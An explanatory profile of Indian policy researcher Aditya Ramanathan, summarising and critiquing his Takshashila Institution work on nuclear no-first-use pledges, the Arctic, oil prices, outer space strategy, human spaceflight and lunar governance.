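# Aditya Ramanathan: career and work on military technology, nuclear weapons and outer space

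## Career and position at the Takshashila Institution

Aditya Ramanathan is a policy researcher and former journalist who heads the work on advanced military technologies and outer space at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, India. He writes on nuclear weapons policy, the role of outer space in rivalry between states, India's maritime interests, and the effect of new technology on the Indian armed forces. He and Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general, edited *The Sheathed Sword* (2022), an anthology on whether nuclear-armed states could promise not to use their nuclear weapons first.

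Ramanathan works for the Takshashila Institution, an independent centre for research and education in public policy. Nitin Pai, who directs it, and Narayan Ramachandran co-founded it. Its researchers work on economic policy, biology, geospatial data, technology, defence and India's neighbourhood. It also runs fellowships on China, Pakistan and technology, and a policy school that offers a 12-week certificate, a 48-week postgraduate programme and shorter courses. The Takshashila Network for Advanced Studies Conference 2026, a three-day meeting in Bengaluru, drew 53 fellows, 62 mentors and experts, and 30 of the institution's own people.

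Takshashila publishes much of its research itself, under labels such as discussion document (a paper meant to open a policy debate), issue brief and strategic assessment. It published most of Ramanathan's papers this way, but Bloomsbury published the anthology and Springer published a chapter on the Arctic.

### From journalism to policy research

Ramanathan trained as a broadcast journalist. He covered international affairs, business news and features at Mint, an Indian business daily, and as a freelancer, according to the author note in *Seeking a Seat at the Table* (2019), his draft of the Arctic chapter. He has also researched and written on colonial-era Indian military history, according to a short biography from the Takshashila Institution. His staff biographies and author notes don't include a university, a degree or the date he moved to Takshashila.

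Ramanathan was at the Takshashila Institution by mid-2019. His earliest paper in its *Research* list is a discussion document dated 21 June 2019, a critique of nuclear first use written with Shibani Mehta and Kunaal Kini. By December 2019 he was a policy analyst working on India's nuclear weapons policy and maritime affairs. He was also in charge of All Things Policy, the institution's daily public policy podcast, which he had helped set up.

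Ramanathan also co-hosted a second podcast, *Yuddha* ("war"), which was closer to his interest in military history. His co-host was Anirudh Kanisetti, a public historian who was then his colleague. IVM Podcasts billed it as a military history of the subcontinent, from medieval invasions of Southeast Asia to the wars of the twentieth century, with a new episode every second Wednesday. In a typical episode, which Kanisetti (2020) introduced as *The Age of the War Elephant*, the hosts used the 1054 battle of Koppam between the Cholas and the Chalukyas to examine how armies trained, fed and deployed elephants and where the animals were weak. The second season, as listed in Omny's *Yuddha*, covered Timur, Babur's victory at Panipat in 1526 and the Sur Empire.

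The show did not keep to its fortnightly schedule. Chartable lists a notice on 8 April 2020 that the hosts were stuck in India's Covid-19 lockdown, and dates the show's return to 22 July. In December 2021 the hosts announced another break, which they blamed on their day jobs and Kanisetti's first book, in an episode listed on Audible as *YUDDHA Delayed!* Takshashila and the Independent and Public-Spirited Media Foundation supported the show. Ramanathan's current biography describes his work on both podcasts as past.

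### Two early papers: the Arctic and oil

Nuclear weapons were his main subject from the start, but in his first year or so at Takshashila he wrote about a wider range of subjects than he has since. The more ambitious of two examples is a chapter on the Arctic, published in June 2020 in the *Handbook on Geopolitics and Security in the Arctic*, edited by Joachim Weber. Takshashila lists the chapter under March 2021, when it posted the draft.

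The chapter is about why India, far south of the Arctic Circle, wanted a place at the Arctic Council, the forum of the Arctic states. Ramanathan looks for the answer in India's history with Antarctica. In 1956 India asked the UN General Assembly to discuss keeping Antarctica peaceful. Chile and Argentina, which claimed territory there, objected, and India withdrew the proposal later that year, citing the crises in Hungary and Suez. In 1959 twelve countries with a presence on the continent met in Washington and produced the Antarctic Treaty without India. Two decades later, Indira Gandhi's government quietly chartered a Norwegian ship and landed a party in Antarctica in January 1982. By the time of its third expedition, India had done enough science there to gain consultative status under the treaty.

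Ramanathan finds much the same sequence in the Arctic. India opened a research station, Himadri, on Svalbard in 2008, applied to the Arctic Council in November 2012 and became an observer in May 2013. Beforehand, there was a public argument. The defence minister, A.K. Antony, worried that melting ice would let Chinese ships avoid the Malacca and Sunda straits, where India could in theory block them. Shyam Saran, a former foreign secretary, feared a scramble for resources and wanted India to press for a treaty like the Antarctic one, which sets aside territorial claims. According to Ramanathan, India disliked the existing rules in both regions but decided it would have more say by joining than by challenging them.

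The parallel is good, but there is little evidence about India's motives. Ramanathan concedes that India's reasons for applying are partly conjecture. He also cites a former ambassador to Denmark who said that India applied at the last moment, which is about as consistent with a rushed decision as with a considered one.

Ramanathan bases his advice on India's shortage of diplomats. The Indian Foreign Service had about a thousand officers, two-thirds of them spread across 180 missions, or fewer than four per mission. A service that small cannot run an active polar policy. He would therefore have India put science and the environment first, limit the government's role in resource projects to helping commercially viable ones, and let think tanks and academics monitor Arctic politics. He is dismissive of more ambitious proposals such as a nuclear-free Arctic, which would conflict with American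 and Russian missile submarine patrols there.

The oil paper is a quicker piece of work, from the same week in April 2020 as the lockdown notice on *Yuddha*. In *India and the Saudi-Russia Oil Price War*, Ramanathan, Kanisetti and Manur (2020) tried to explain why two large producers were flooding a market that the pandemic had already badly weakened. (Anupam Manur teaches at Takshashila and has a background in economics.) In early March, OPEC, the oil exporters' group, had proposed cutting output by a million barrels a day, provided that its partners, in effect Russia, took half. Russia refused. Saudi Arabia then told its state oil company to raise production from under 9.7 million barrels a day to 12.3 million, and prices fell by more than half.

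The paper has four explanations for this. Riyadh may have let prices crash to force Moscow into sharing the cuts. Or both governments may have wanted to drive out rivals with higher costs, above all American shale producers, who needed about $50 a barrel to break even. Third, the Saudis may have expected demand for oil to fade over the coming decades and wanted to sell as much as they could before then. Fourth, Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, may have acted on impulse, after which neither he nor Vladimir Putin could back down without looking weak.

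Ramanathan and his co-authors treat the four accounts as compatible and do not rank them. This is a little generous, because the Saudis wanted prices to rise again in the first account and stood to gain from keeping them low in the second. The paper is more definite about whether Saudi Arabia or Russia could endure low prices longer. Saudi oil cost about $10 a barrel to produce and Russian oil about $20, but Saudi Arabia needed a price near $80 to balance its budget, while Russia needed about $40.

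The advice to India is the same whichever explanation is right. India imports nearly 80% of the oil it uses, and each dollar increase in the price adds 107 billion rupees to its annual import bill, so it normally gains a lot when oil is cheap. But demand and tax revenue had collapsed during the lockdown, so India would miss most of that gain. It could still benefit by storing oil. Its underground reserves held roughly five days' worth of imports, and commercial refineries held another 65. Ramanathan and colleagues wanted the government's reserve agency to consider buying whenever Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell below $45, and to pay for extra storage in the United Arab Emirates. They also suggested state credit for struggling airlines so they could lock in low fuel prices.

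### Collaborators

His later papers cover neither subject. Since 2021 he has written mostly about nuclear weapons and space, often with co-authors.

Menon, Ramanathan's co-editor on *The Sheathed Sword*, directs Takshashila's Strategic Studies Programme and holds academic posts in Bengaluru. Aditya Pareek, another journalism graduate, was Ramanathan's most frequent co-author in 2021 and 2022. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Aditya Pareek*, he was a research analyst there with interests in undersea strategy and the militarisation of space. He and Ramanathan wrote together on American nuclear policy, space as a geopolitical environment and space stations.

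Ramanathan has also worked with two senior colleagues on subjects outside those fields. Shambhavi Naik, Takshashila's head of research, has a doctorate in cancer biology. She and Ramanathan published an article, *The New Bioweapons Peril*, in January 2022, and both signed the institution's submissions to a parliamentary committee on the 2022 and 2023 science budgets. Pranay Kotasthane, the deputy director, also signed the submission on the 2022 budget and was one of Ramanathan's three co-authors on a December 2023 working paper about the technological and economic effects of the Israel-Hamas war.

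Adya Madhavan, a more recent collaborator, wrote an issue brief with Ramanathan on what war in West Asia means for India. She studied history and international relations at Ashoka University. The Takshashila Institution lists artificial intelligence, military technologies and ethics among her interests.

### Present post and programme

The Takshashila Institution uses three titles for Ramanathan. It lists him as a Research Fellow in his main biography, an Associate Fellow on its June 2026 team page, and Chairperson on his programme's page. One version of the biography uses both fellow titles, with Associate Fellow in the heading and Research Fellow in the text.

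The order of Ramanathan's two fellow titles does not suggest a promotion. Takshashila announced him as a Research Fellow for a *Book Event* on *The Sheathed Sword* in November 2022, and his May 2024 biography gave the same title. Yet the *Team Takshashila* page listed him as an Associate Fellow in July 2025 and still did in June 2026. Probably nobody made the pages consistent. Chairperson seems to be a job rather than a rank, since Naik chairs the Advanced Biology programme and Kotasthane chairs the one on high-tech geopolitics. Ramanathan was already heading his own programme by May 2024, so the title of Chairperson need not mean a new post.

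The programme used to go by the name Advanced Military Technologies, and outer space is now in the title as well. Its stated purpose, in the Takshashila Institution's *Advanced Military Technologies and Outer Space*, is to chart what high technology does to India's military transformation. It has three focus areas:

- Space power, which covers space technology in international relations, its support for forces on the ground, and space as a strategic domain in its own right.
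- Nuclear powers, meaning how rivalries and new technologies change the size and character of nuclear arsenals.
- Critical and emerging military technologies. Here the subjects are remotely piloted aircraft, artificial intelligence and advanced computing, along with India's part in international negotiations about them.

The team consists of Ramanathan; Ashwin Prasad Rao, a staff research analyst; and Madhavan, whose formal post is in the high-tech geopolitics programme. The Takshashila Institution's older *Advanced Military Technologies* page lists an earlier team of Ramanathan, Menon and Anushka Saxena, who studies the Chinese military. The programme offers a four-week online course on space power and has two newsletters. Prasad Rao writes *The Orrery*, on space policy as seen from India, and Madhavan writes *Grammar of War*, on how technology changes the way armies fight.

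Takshashila's list of Ramanathan's research includes some work that he did not write. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (December 2024) is by Madhavan and Satya Sahu, and two 2022 briefs on space cooperation and nuclear policy are credited to Shrikrishna Upadhyaya alone.

The programme's recent newspaper articles are also by Ramanathan's colleagues. The Takshashila Institution's news page has nearly 350 entries from October 2018 to July 2026, almost all of them opinion articles, and none is by him. Only three entries date from before July 2022, so the page is weak evidence about his earlier years. It has many entries for 2025 and 2026, which makes his absence in those years more significant. Madhavan published "Military AI needs meaningful human oversight, not formal approval" in Moneycontrol on 12 June 2026 and "Moving from drone purchases to drone partnerships" in The Hindu on 20 June.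 Prasad Rao wrote about the race to the Moon for the Deccan Herald in April 2026.

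## Nuclear weapons and no first use

A state that makes a no-first-use (NFU) pledge gives up the option of using nuclear weapons before anyone has used them against it. Ramanathan has argued for such pledges since his first Takshashila paper in June 2019. He defended India's pledge a few months later, and by 2021 he wanted all the openly nuclear-armed states to make one together, an arrangement known as global no first use (GNFU).

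### The 2019 critique of first use

In *Nuclear First Use* (2019), Ramanathan, Mehta and Kini count eight states that openly possess nuclear weapons. They exclude Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal. Only China and India have declared a no-first-use policy, and India makes an exception for mass attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan and North Korea have not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Ramanathan, Mehta and Kini argue that China and India differ because both are vast countries, safe from large-scale invasion, and because the civilians who shaped their policies saw the bomb more as a political tool than as extra firepower.

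Ramanathan and his co-authors examine six motives for keeping the first-use option:

- disarming a rival by destroying its nuclear forces in one strike;
- deterring an attack by conventional forces;
- extended deterrence, which means protecting allies under a nuclear umbrella;
- compellence, or using threats to make a rival change the status quo;
- preventive strikes on another state's nuclear weapons programme;
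- conquest, or victory in a civil war.

They discuss the disarming strike at greatest length. A state that wants to carry one out, or fears one, needs a very large arsenal, and by 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly 64,000 bombs between them. It also has to keep its missiles on hair-trigger alert, which makes false alarms dangerous. In 1960 American warning systems registered the moon rising over Norway as a Soviet attack. In 1979 the systems reported 2,200 incoming missiles because someone had loaded a training tape. Hypersonic missiles leave less time to react, anti-satellite weapons can blind the warning system, and failures in artificial intelligence could add to the confusion. They think even a small chance that a handful of the victim's missiles would survive should deter a rational leader. A completely successful strike could still fill the upper atmosphere with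 soot and ruin harvests, although they concede that scientists dispute some of the estimates.

A nuclear threat deters a conventional attack more easily if the attacker has no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed attacker, the defender is threatening to destroy itself as well. Some states try to make the threat more believable with small battlefield weapons, hoping that a limited strike will stop the war. Ramanathan and colleagues object that this relies on deterrence working in the middle of a war that deterrence has already failed to prevent. They argue, for example, that if North Korea's Kim Jong-un struck American bases in Guam and Japan to make Washington back down, he would probably give American leaders the political cover to escalate. Battlefield weapons are also not a cheap substitute for soldiers, since they need their own storage and command systems and a lot of conventional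 troops to guard them.

Extended deterrence is the hardest case for the paper because the allies themselves want a first-use policy. Japan, South Korea, Britain and France objected when Barack Obama considered a no-first-use pledge in 2016. Ramanathan and his co-authors argue that a first-use policy puts those allies in more danger, because an adversary that suffers a nuclear strike may retaliate against them. They propose that the United States reassure its allies with joint exercises, missile defences and consistent statements, and note that a pledge can make an exception for biological and chemical attacks, as India's does.

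They treat the other three motives, compellence, prevention and conquest, more briefly. They cite a 2017 study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who argue that compellence rarely works because the state making the threat usually cares less about the outcome than its target does. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the one historical case of compellence by nuclear attack, and some historians think the Soviet declaration of war did as much to bring about Japan's surrender. Preventive nuclear strikes are mostly unnecessary because conventional attacks can work. Saboteurs wrecked the Norwegian heavy water plant in 1943, and Israeli jets destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. If a state used nuclear weapons for conquest, other states would isolate it and help its enemies. The paper's main remedy is nuclear deterrence, though this would also protect the aggressor from direct attack. An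 NFU norm would do very little to prevent nuclear conquest, since a leader prepared to bomb a rebellious city is unlikely to feel bound by a pledge.

The paper argues that the threat of first use isn't credible, but also that it is frightening enough to drive arms races and make crises less stable. These criticisms are hard to reconcile. Ramanathan and his co-authors recognize the problem, at least for extended deterrence, where they call the threat too weak to deter a conventional attack but strong enough to raise tension once a crisis has begun. They could be right, but if a small chance of nuclear use alarms an adversary during a crisis, it may also make that adversary more careful beforehand. Defenders of first use rely on this effect, and the paper doesn't really rule it out.

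Ramanathan and his co-authors also give a thin explanation for why first-use policies persist, which they blame on institutional inertia. Tannenwald (2019), who also favours NFU, gives a better one in *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy*. She argues that states facing a stronger conventional army tend to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. Pakistan does so against India. Moscow made an NFU pledge in 1982 and dropped it in 1993, as its conventional forces decayed. China fits the pattern less neatly, since it made its pledge in 1964 with a peasant army.

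### Defending India's pledge

In August 2019 Rajnath Singh, India's defence minister, visited Pokhran, the site of the country's nuclear tests, and suggested that the future of its no-first-use (NFU) policy would depend on circumstances. *Much Ado About India's No-first-use Nuke Policy* (Dalton, 2019) said that India had appeared to nullify its doctrine during a dispute with Pakistan. Ramanathan replied a month later in The Wire with *The Case Against Weakening India's No First Use Policy*.

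Indian critics of India's no-first-use pledge argued that Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons shielded terrorists based there, and that India should threaten to destroy the Pakistani arsenal first. They had in mind the Nasr, a nuclear-capable rocket that Pakistan unveiled in 2011. Pakistan apparently built it in response to Cold Start, an Indian army plan to seize shallow strips of Pakistani territory. Ramanathan thinks the Nasr is a poor weapon. Its range is only 70 kilometres, so its crew would have to stay close to the fighting, get accurate news of moving Indian columns, and fire before Indian aircraft or artillery found them.

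Pakistan could use longer-range missiles from safer positions, but it couldn't control how India interpreted the attack. Indian leaders might mistake a few detonations for the start of a much larger strike. Even if they understood that the attack was limited, they would have little reason to limit themselves to a proportionate reply. Ramanathan concludes that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if the state's survival was at stake, whatever it hinted beforehand. India would therefore gain nothing by threatening to strike first. It could not destroy the whole Pakistani arsenal, and doing so would become even harder as Pakistan moved some of its weapons to sea.

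His positive case for the pledge is military. He argues that if India uses force against Pakistan, NFU will help keep nuclear weapons out of the conflict for longer, giving India more room to fight and outside powers less reason to press for an early end. This is a good argument for India, but it gives Pakistan a reason to refuse the same pledge, as it has done when India proposed one. If NFU leaves more room for conventional war, India benefits more because it has the bigger army.

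The Wire also published an interview with Vipin Narang, a scholar of nuclear strategy, who doubted that India's no-first-use policy was still intact. He argued that Pakistani aggression had led India to explore options for striking Pakistan's arsenal pre-emptively.

### From American policy to a global pledge

Ramanathan's next paper on the subject, *The US & No First Use* (Ramanathan and Pareek, 2021), took up the review of American nuclear policy that Joe Biden's administration began in July 2021. Biden had written the year before that the sole purpose of the arsenal should be to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against one. The paper treats a "sole purpose" declaration as nearly the same as NFU in practice.

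China's growing arsenal, which the Pentagon had just forecast would reach at least 1,000 warheads by 2030, complicated the case for a no-first-use pledge. Ramanathan and Pareek thought that China was trying to protect its forces from an American first strike and was unlikely to be seeking victory in a nuclear war. On that reading, fear of first use was driving China's expansion, which gave Washington a reason to discuss a pledge sooner.

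The note mainly argues that a threat to retaliate is more credible than a threat of first use, because a state with an NFU pledge only has to show that it would hit back. A state that threatens first use has to convince its adversary that it will risk its own destruction. It can expose some of its weapons to attack, so that a crisis might escalate beyond its control, but then the adversary must believe that it is much more willing to take risks and couldn't pull the weapons back. Or it can build a larger arsenal, but then the adversary must believe that it would accept terrible losses merely because the other side's would be worse.

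The comparison shows that a threat to retaliate is easy to believe, but critics of no first use doubt the promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A state could retaliate reliably and still break that promise. Ramanathan and Pareek also give a better reply, that the pledge requires little because nuclear powers already behave this way to varying extents.

They expect three benefits for a state that makes the pledge. It would not need the surveillance systems and highly accurate missiles that a disarming strike requires. Its conventional forces would be a stronger deterrent in limited conflicts, because an adversary would worry less about early nuclear use. It could also keep a smaller arsenal at lower alert, with less risk of accidents.

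A global agreement would extend this to all eight states. Arms control treaties usually limit particular weapons, need verification and lose their relevance as technology changes. Ramanathan and Pareek list the Anti-Ballistic Missile, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces and Open Skies treaties among those that have recently collapsed. A GNFU agreement would require only a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, without limiting the weapons themselves. American allies might object to it less than to a unilateral US declaration, because their adversaries would make the same pledge. Ramanathan and Pareek proposed that India, as an American partner with its own NFU policy, press the Biden administration to propose talks and to reassure Japan and Australia. The administration did not take up the idea, and the review, published in October 2022, rejected both NFU and sole purpose.

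Nitin Pai, Takshashila's director, had also argued in a newspaper column, *No first use, for us and for all*, that India should champion GNFU once it could count on retaliating by land, air and sea.

A third paper, the Takshashila Institution's *NPT RevCon Shows Why NPT Should Give Way to Global No First*, followed in August 2022, during a conference in New York to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Takshashila's research list credits it to Shrikrishna Upadhyaya alone, but the paper's credit line reads "compiled by" Upadhyaya "with inputs from" Ramanathan. It is best read as Upadhyaya's summary of Ramanathan's earlier work. Most of it condenses the 2019 and 2021 papers, leaving out compellence and conquest.

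The new material criticises the treaty, which Upadhyaya calls an unfair bargain in which five recognised nuclear powers policed everyone else and did little to keep their own promise to disarm. The treaty also does little about first use. He wants governments to pursue GNFU instead, because he thinks nuclear states are more likely to give up first use than to give up their weapons. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that GNFU can replace the treaty. The treaty restricts states without nuclear weapons, and a pledge among eight nuclear powers would not.

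### *The Sheathed Sword*

Bloomsbury published *The Sheathed Sword*, edited by Menon and Ramanathan, on 30 September 2022. The editors believe a nuclear attack is now more likely to result from miscommunication, misjudgment or accident than from a deliberate decision, and they ask whether a global no-first-use pledge is a desirable and feasible way to lower that risk.

*The Sheathed Sword* has 26 contributors and a foreword by Shivshankar Menon, an Indian diplomat. Perlego's listing shows 21 chapters in four parts. The opening chapters cover the role of nuclear weapons in global security, and include Prakash Menon's essay on the "seven deadly sins" of nuclear strategy. The next two are on coercion and the climatic effects of nuclear war, the latter by Owen Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues. Nina Tannenwald, Rajesh Rajagopalan, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press then debate no first use. The last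 and longest part has chapters on the United States, Russia, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea, Japan and Turkey, but not Britain. Ramanathan has no signed chapter, so his views are easier to find in his papers.

The editors also picked people who disagreed with them. The book includes Colin Gray and Matthew Kroenig, whom Ramanathan and his co-authors had cited in 2019 as believers in nuclear superiority, and Lieber and Press, whom they had cited for the claim that accurate missiles make disarming strikes more feasible.

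Kroenig wrote the chapter on American strategy. In his other work he argues that the side with the larger arsenal has an advantage in a crisis because it can threaten to kill more people than the other side can. In a roundtable on that work in the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Charles Glaser replied that Kroenig underestimates the damage a smaller arsenal can do. He argued that if the weaker side can make the stronger side's society collapse, extra warheads do not increase the stronger side's resolve. Glaser also suggested that in many crises between nuclear powers nobody considers using the weapons at all. His first point is close to Ramanathan's and seems right for large arsenals, but it is less convincing for a very small one, which a first strike might nearly destroy.

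Kroenig also argues that the United States needs a robust and flexible nuclear force to protect its more than thirty treaty allies, an argument that doesn't depend on winning a nuclear exchange. The Pentagon has made a related case against NFU, saying that uncertainty about what would trigger an American nuclear response makes adversaries cautious. Tannenwald answered this in a 2019 essay. She argues that American conventional forces can already deter or defeat nearly everything short of a nuclear attack, while the threat of first use may tempt Russia or China to strike early in a crisis. She doubts that the ambiguity deters much, citing Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine, which it failed to prevent.

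Tannenwald acknowledges two difficulties. A no-first-use pledge might make no difference to North Korea, which could fear losing its weapons to a conventional attack and use them early. A force built only to retaliate may also have to aim at cities, since there is little point in hitting empty silos. She calls the second objection legitimate, but replies that existing plans to hit military targets would also kill enormous numbers of civilians.

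At the launch on 25 November 2022, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Sheathed Sword*, Menon said that a global no first use (GNFU) pledge would lower alert levels and so the chance of an accident. He said that over time it would also give states fewer reasons to build forces for a first strike, provided they were sure of being able to retaliate. Ramanathan made the narrower claim that GNFU is only a pledge, which has some value as a signal of a state's policy but, unlike an arms control treaty, doesn't regulate the structure of nuclear forces.

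Menon's results depend on rivals believing the signal. Tannenwald thinks a pledge becomes credible when a state builds its forces around it. In 2019 her best example was China, which stored warheads apart from missiles and did not keep its forces ready to launch on warning. That example has weakened. China may now have put a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, according to the Asia Research Institute's *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction*. Cheng (2026) reports in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* that some American officials assume China has abandoned NFU altogether, though she treats this as a worst-case assumption. Leaving forces out of the deal therefore makes GNFU harder to trust, even though it makes it easier to sign.

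A global pledge would also be politically difficult. Some of the book's sceptics saw merit in one if certain geopolitical conditions were met first. Tannenwald's own long list of conditions includes some kind of settlement between India and Pakistan on Kashmir, a non-aggression pact between the United States and North Korea, and answers to Russian worries about missile defence and NATO. Meeting these conditions would remove many of the most likely causes of nuclear war before any pledge was made.

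### India's arsenal

In 2024 Ramanathan told The New Indian Express that nobody outside government knows the exact size of India's nuclear arsenal, but that most studies put it at 150 to 200 warheads. If the number was rising, he thought, this was a direct response to China, because India had to be sure that enough of its weapons would survive a Chinese first strike. He called India's response cautious and well-reasoned. The Takshashila Institution reproduced his remarks in *Aditya Ramanathan quoted in the TNIE on India's military buildup*.

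The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that India had 172 warheads in January 2024 and 180 in January 2025, both well within Ramanathan's range. China's arsenal grew much faster, from an estimated 410 warheads in January 2023 to 500 a year later, according to SIPRI figures cited by the Asia Research Institute. These figures fit Ramanathan's explanation but can't confirm it, because India must also consider Pakistan.

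His remarks also suggest that an NFU state can only partly stay out of nuclear competition. It can do without the weapons needed for a disarming strike, but the number it needs for retaliation still depends on how many of them its rival could destroy. Ramanathan and Pareek had described the same chain in 2021, in which American forces worry China, China's expansion worries India, and India's expansion gives Pakistan a reason to build more.

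## Outer space as a field of strategy

Armed forces and economies depend on satellites to carry messages, fix positions and watch the ground. When Ramanathan published his first long paper on space in September 2021, India had a new military space agency and had shot down one of its own satellites in a test. Indian officials had begun to draft space doctrines, but there had been little discussion of what India would want from a war in space. He and Pareek hoped to give these officials a common set of assumptions.

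### Orbits and the command of space

*Space as a Geopolitical Environment* (Ramanathan and Pareek, 2021) defines geopolitics broadly as the politics of human geography. Places become important when people find uses for them, as sailors did when they turned the seas from barriers into routes. Nobody lives in space permanently and no state has a recognised territorial claim there, but orbits still affect politics because people on Earth rely on the satellites in them.

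A satellite's altitude largely determines what it is good for. At 200 kilometres it circles the Earth in 88 minutes, and many imaging and reconnaissance satellites fly in such low orbits. At about 35,800 kilometres it takes 24 hours and seems to hover over one place, which suits communications and early warning. Navigation satellites fly in between, where they need costly shielding against belts of trapped radiation. More than 70% of satellites are in low Earth orbit, below roughly 1,900 kilometres, and existing missiles can reach many of them.

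A satellite needs very little fuel to stay in orbit but much more to change course, so an adversary tracking it can predict where it will be in an hour. Donald Trump and some Indian military writers have called space the "ultimate high ground". Ramanathan and Pareek accept the comparison only for the view that space offers, since a satellite has no terrain to hide behind and cannot dig in.

Geography on the ground also affects space launches. The Earth's rotation gives a rocket a push if it launches eastwards, and the push is strongest near the equator. Israel launches westwards to avoid flying over states with which it has troubled relations, so it loses the push and has to keep its satellites small. India has a milder version of the problem, as some of its rockets must change course to avoid Sri Lanka.

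Ramanathan and Pareek find it misleading to treat space as a higher part of the sky, as air forces tend to do, because satellites manoeuvre much less than aircraft and air power is a purely military idea, while space power also includes commerce and science. They borrow their main concepts from two scholars who adapted naval theory. John Klein's "celestial lines of communication" are the routes that space activity depends on, both orbital paths and radio links to the ground. Bleddyn Bowen compares Earth's orbits to a coastline, where states act mainly to influence events on land. They also adopt Bowen's concept of the "command of space", which means the ability to use space, deny it to others, or both.

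Ramanathan and Pareek apply these ideas to anti-satellite missiles. A satellite in low orbit is exposed and predictable, so a missile can destroy it and cut the enemy's line of communication. But the wreckage stays in orbit and endangers the attacker's satellites as well. Three years after China's 2007 test, trackers were following 3,037 pieces of its debris, and an estimated 32,000 smaller pieces remained untracked. They cite an estimate that if China and India each destroyed three low satellites, the debris could cause 60 to 75 collisions in a decade. Jamming, false signals and cyber attacks can deny an enemy the use of space without creating debris. An army can also bomb ground stations, so much of a space war could happen on Earth.

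Their definition of command is rather loose. Two rivals that can jam each other's satellites both have command of space at the same time, and so does a state with good jammers and no satellites. The definition does suit a weaker power, which may be content to deny its rivals the use of space, a possibility they think Klein overlooked. They also caution that India could not use its position in orbit to limit its involvement in a border war with China or Pakistan, as an island power might once have used the sea.

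### Human spaceflight

Ramanathan's later space papers focus more on what India should build and whom it should work with. In February 2022, he and Pareek warned in *Space Stations*, a short Takshashila Institution research note, that India would remain far behind the United States, Russia and China even if it met its deadlines for a crewed flight (2023) and an experimental station (2030). They advised India to collaborate with other states and with companies instead of building everything alone.

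The deadlines soon became more ambitious. In October 2023 Prime Minister Narendra Modi told officials that India should have a space station by 2035 and send an Indian to the Moon by 2040. Earlier that month the head of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the state space agency, had said developing a station would take 20 to 25 years. Gaganyaan, the project to put Indians in orbit on an Indian rocket, had already missed its 2022 target.

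A month later, *Human Spaceflight* (Ramanathan 2023) considered how India could meet the new dates. India appeared to be following China, which mastered orbital flight, then flew small stations, then assembled a large one. Ramanathan thought this was a poor model. China spent about $12 billion on space in 2022, while ISRO's budget for 2022–23 was about $1.64 billion. China also had little choice but to work mostly alone, since American law makes cooperation with it almost impossible and its main partner, Russia, is short of money. India, however, could work with the American, European and Japanese agencies.

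He made three recommendations:

- India should tie Gaganyaan and its station to the commercial market in low Earth orbit. NASA, the American space agency, was funding private successors to the International Space Station, and two of the companies involved, Blue Origin and Voyager Space, had shown interest in using the Gaganyaan capsule. In return, Indian crews might gain experience on their stations.
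- The government should encourage joint ventures between Indian and foreign companies.
- India should join Artemis, the American-led programme to return people to the Moon.

Ramanathan's strongest argument is for India joining Artemis. To land people on the Moon alone, ISRO would need a heavier rocket, a new capsule and a lander that could take off again. The European and Japanese agencies were getting seats on Artemis flights in exchange for hardware. A seat on an American lander would meet Modi's goal of putting an Indian on the Moon. Ramanathan acknowledged the programme's problems, including an expensive rocket, an untested lander and the risk that governments would stop funding it.

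His commercial advice is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. He expected private stations to have few paying customers beyond governments and research laboratories, and warned that there might be too many stations for the market. An owner might have to abandon a station that lost too much money. If India shared costs with these companies, it would also be exposed to the risk that they failed.

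### Rules for the Moon

*Understanding the Lunar Governance Challenge* (Ramanathan, 2024) examined who may do what on the Moon. Permanently shadowed craters near its poles may hold at least 600 million tons of water ice, which crews could melt for drinking water or split into hydrogen and oxygen for rockets. Ramanathan expected a surge of missions over the next decade, but the existing rules barely covered who could take the ice or how close one state could work to another's base.

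The basic space law, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, bars states from claiming territory on the Moon, building military bases there or placing weapons of mass destruction in space. States are responsible for what their companies do and must avoid "harmful interference" with one another, a term whose meaning is still contested. The treaty contains little about mining. In a review essay the previous August, Ramanathan (2023) had credited Everett Dolman, a theorist of space geopolitics, with an early warning that the treaty was becoming outdated.

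The 1979 Moon Treaty was an attempt to regulate mining that largely failed. It calls the Moon the "common heritage of mankind" and provides for an international regime to manage its resources. India presented working papers that helped shape this idea, then signed the treaty without ratifying it. By Ramanathan's count, only 17 states had ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

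The Artemis Accords, which eight states launched in 2020, give explorers more freedom. A state must sign these non-binding principles before it can join the Artemis programme, although signing does not make it a member. India signed in June 2023. Most of the principles restate existing space law. The three controversial ones allow signatories to extract resources, protect historic sites, and declare "safety zones" around their operations. The zones are supposed to be temporary, but the Accords set no time limit, so one around a permanent base could last for decades. Ramanathan worried that heritage sites could also become territorial claims in practice, though he noted that the Accords call for jointly agreed standards.

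Ramanathan argued that India's interests had changed since it helped negotiate the Moon Treaty. In the 1970s, as a newcomer to space, India gained from rules that held back the leading powers. It now wanted freedom to land and mine on the Moon, and reasonable limits on the United States and China, which would probably get there first.

Ramanathan thought India's approach should depend on how far the United States and China progressed. If neither got far, states would have little reason to write new rules. If one was far ahead, states would struggle to agree on them. If both were strong, they would have more reason to accept mutual limits. He thought it unlikely that both would stall or that China would take the lead within two decades. That left a close race or an American lead, and in either case he wanted India to practise "friendly restraint", which meant encouraging the United States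 to act responsibly. He also wanted India to say publicly that it seeks a binding multilateral treaty, support a forum where Artemis signatories can discuss the disputed principles, and back new working groups in the UN committee on outer space.

The history in the paper gives his scenarios some support. The superpowers agreed on the Outer Space Treaty while both were racing to the Moon, and talks on the Moon Treaty slowed once the Apollo landings ended and the Soviets had no real plans to follow. But two strong powers could also quarrel over the same patches of ice, and Ramanathan conceded that good rules were far from certain.

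The larger weakness is that he did not explain what leverage India would have if Washington refused the binding treaty he asked for. On nuclear weapons, he had settled for a pledge. Restraint between friendly countries also does little about China, which has not signed the Accords. Of his three steps, only the treaty and the UN working groups would involve China.

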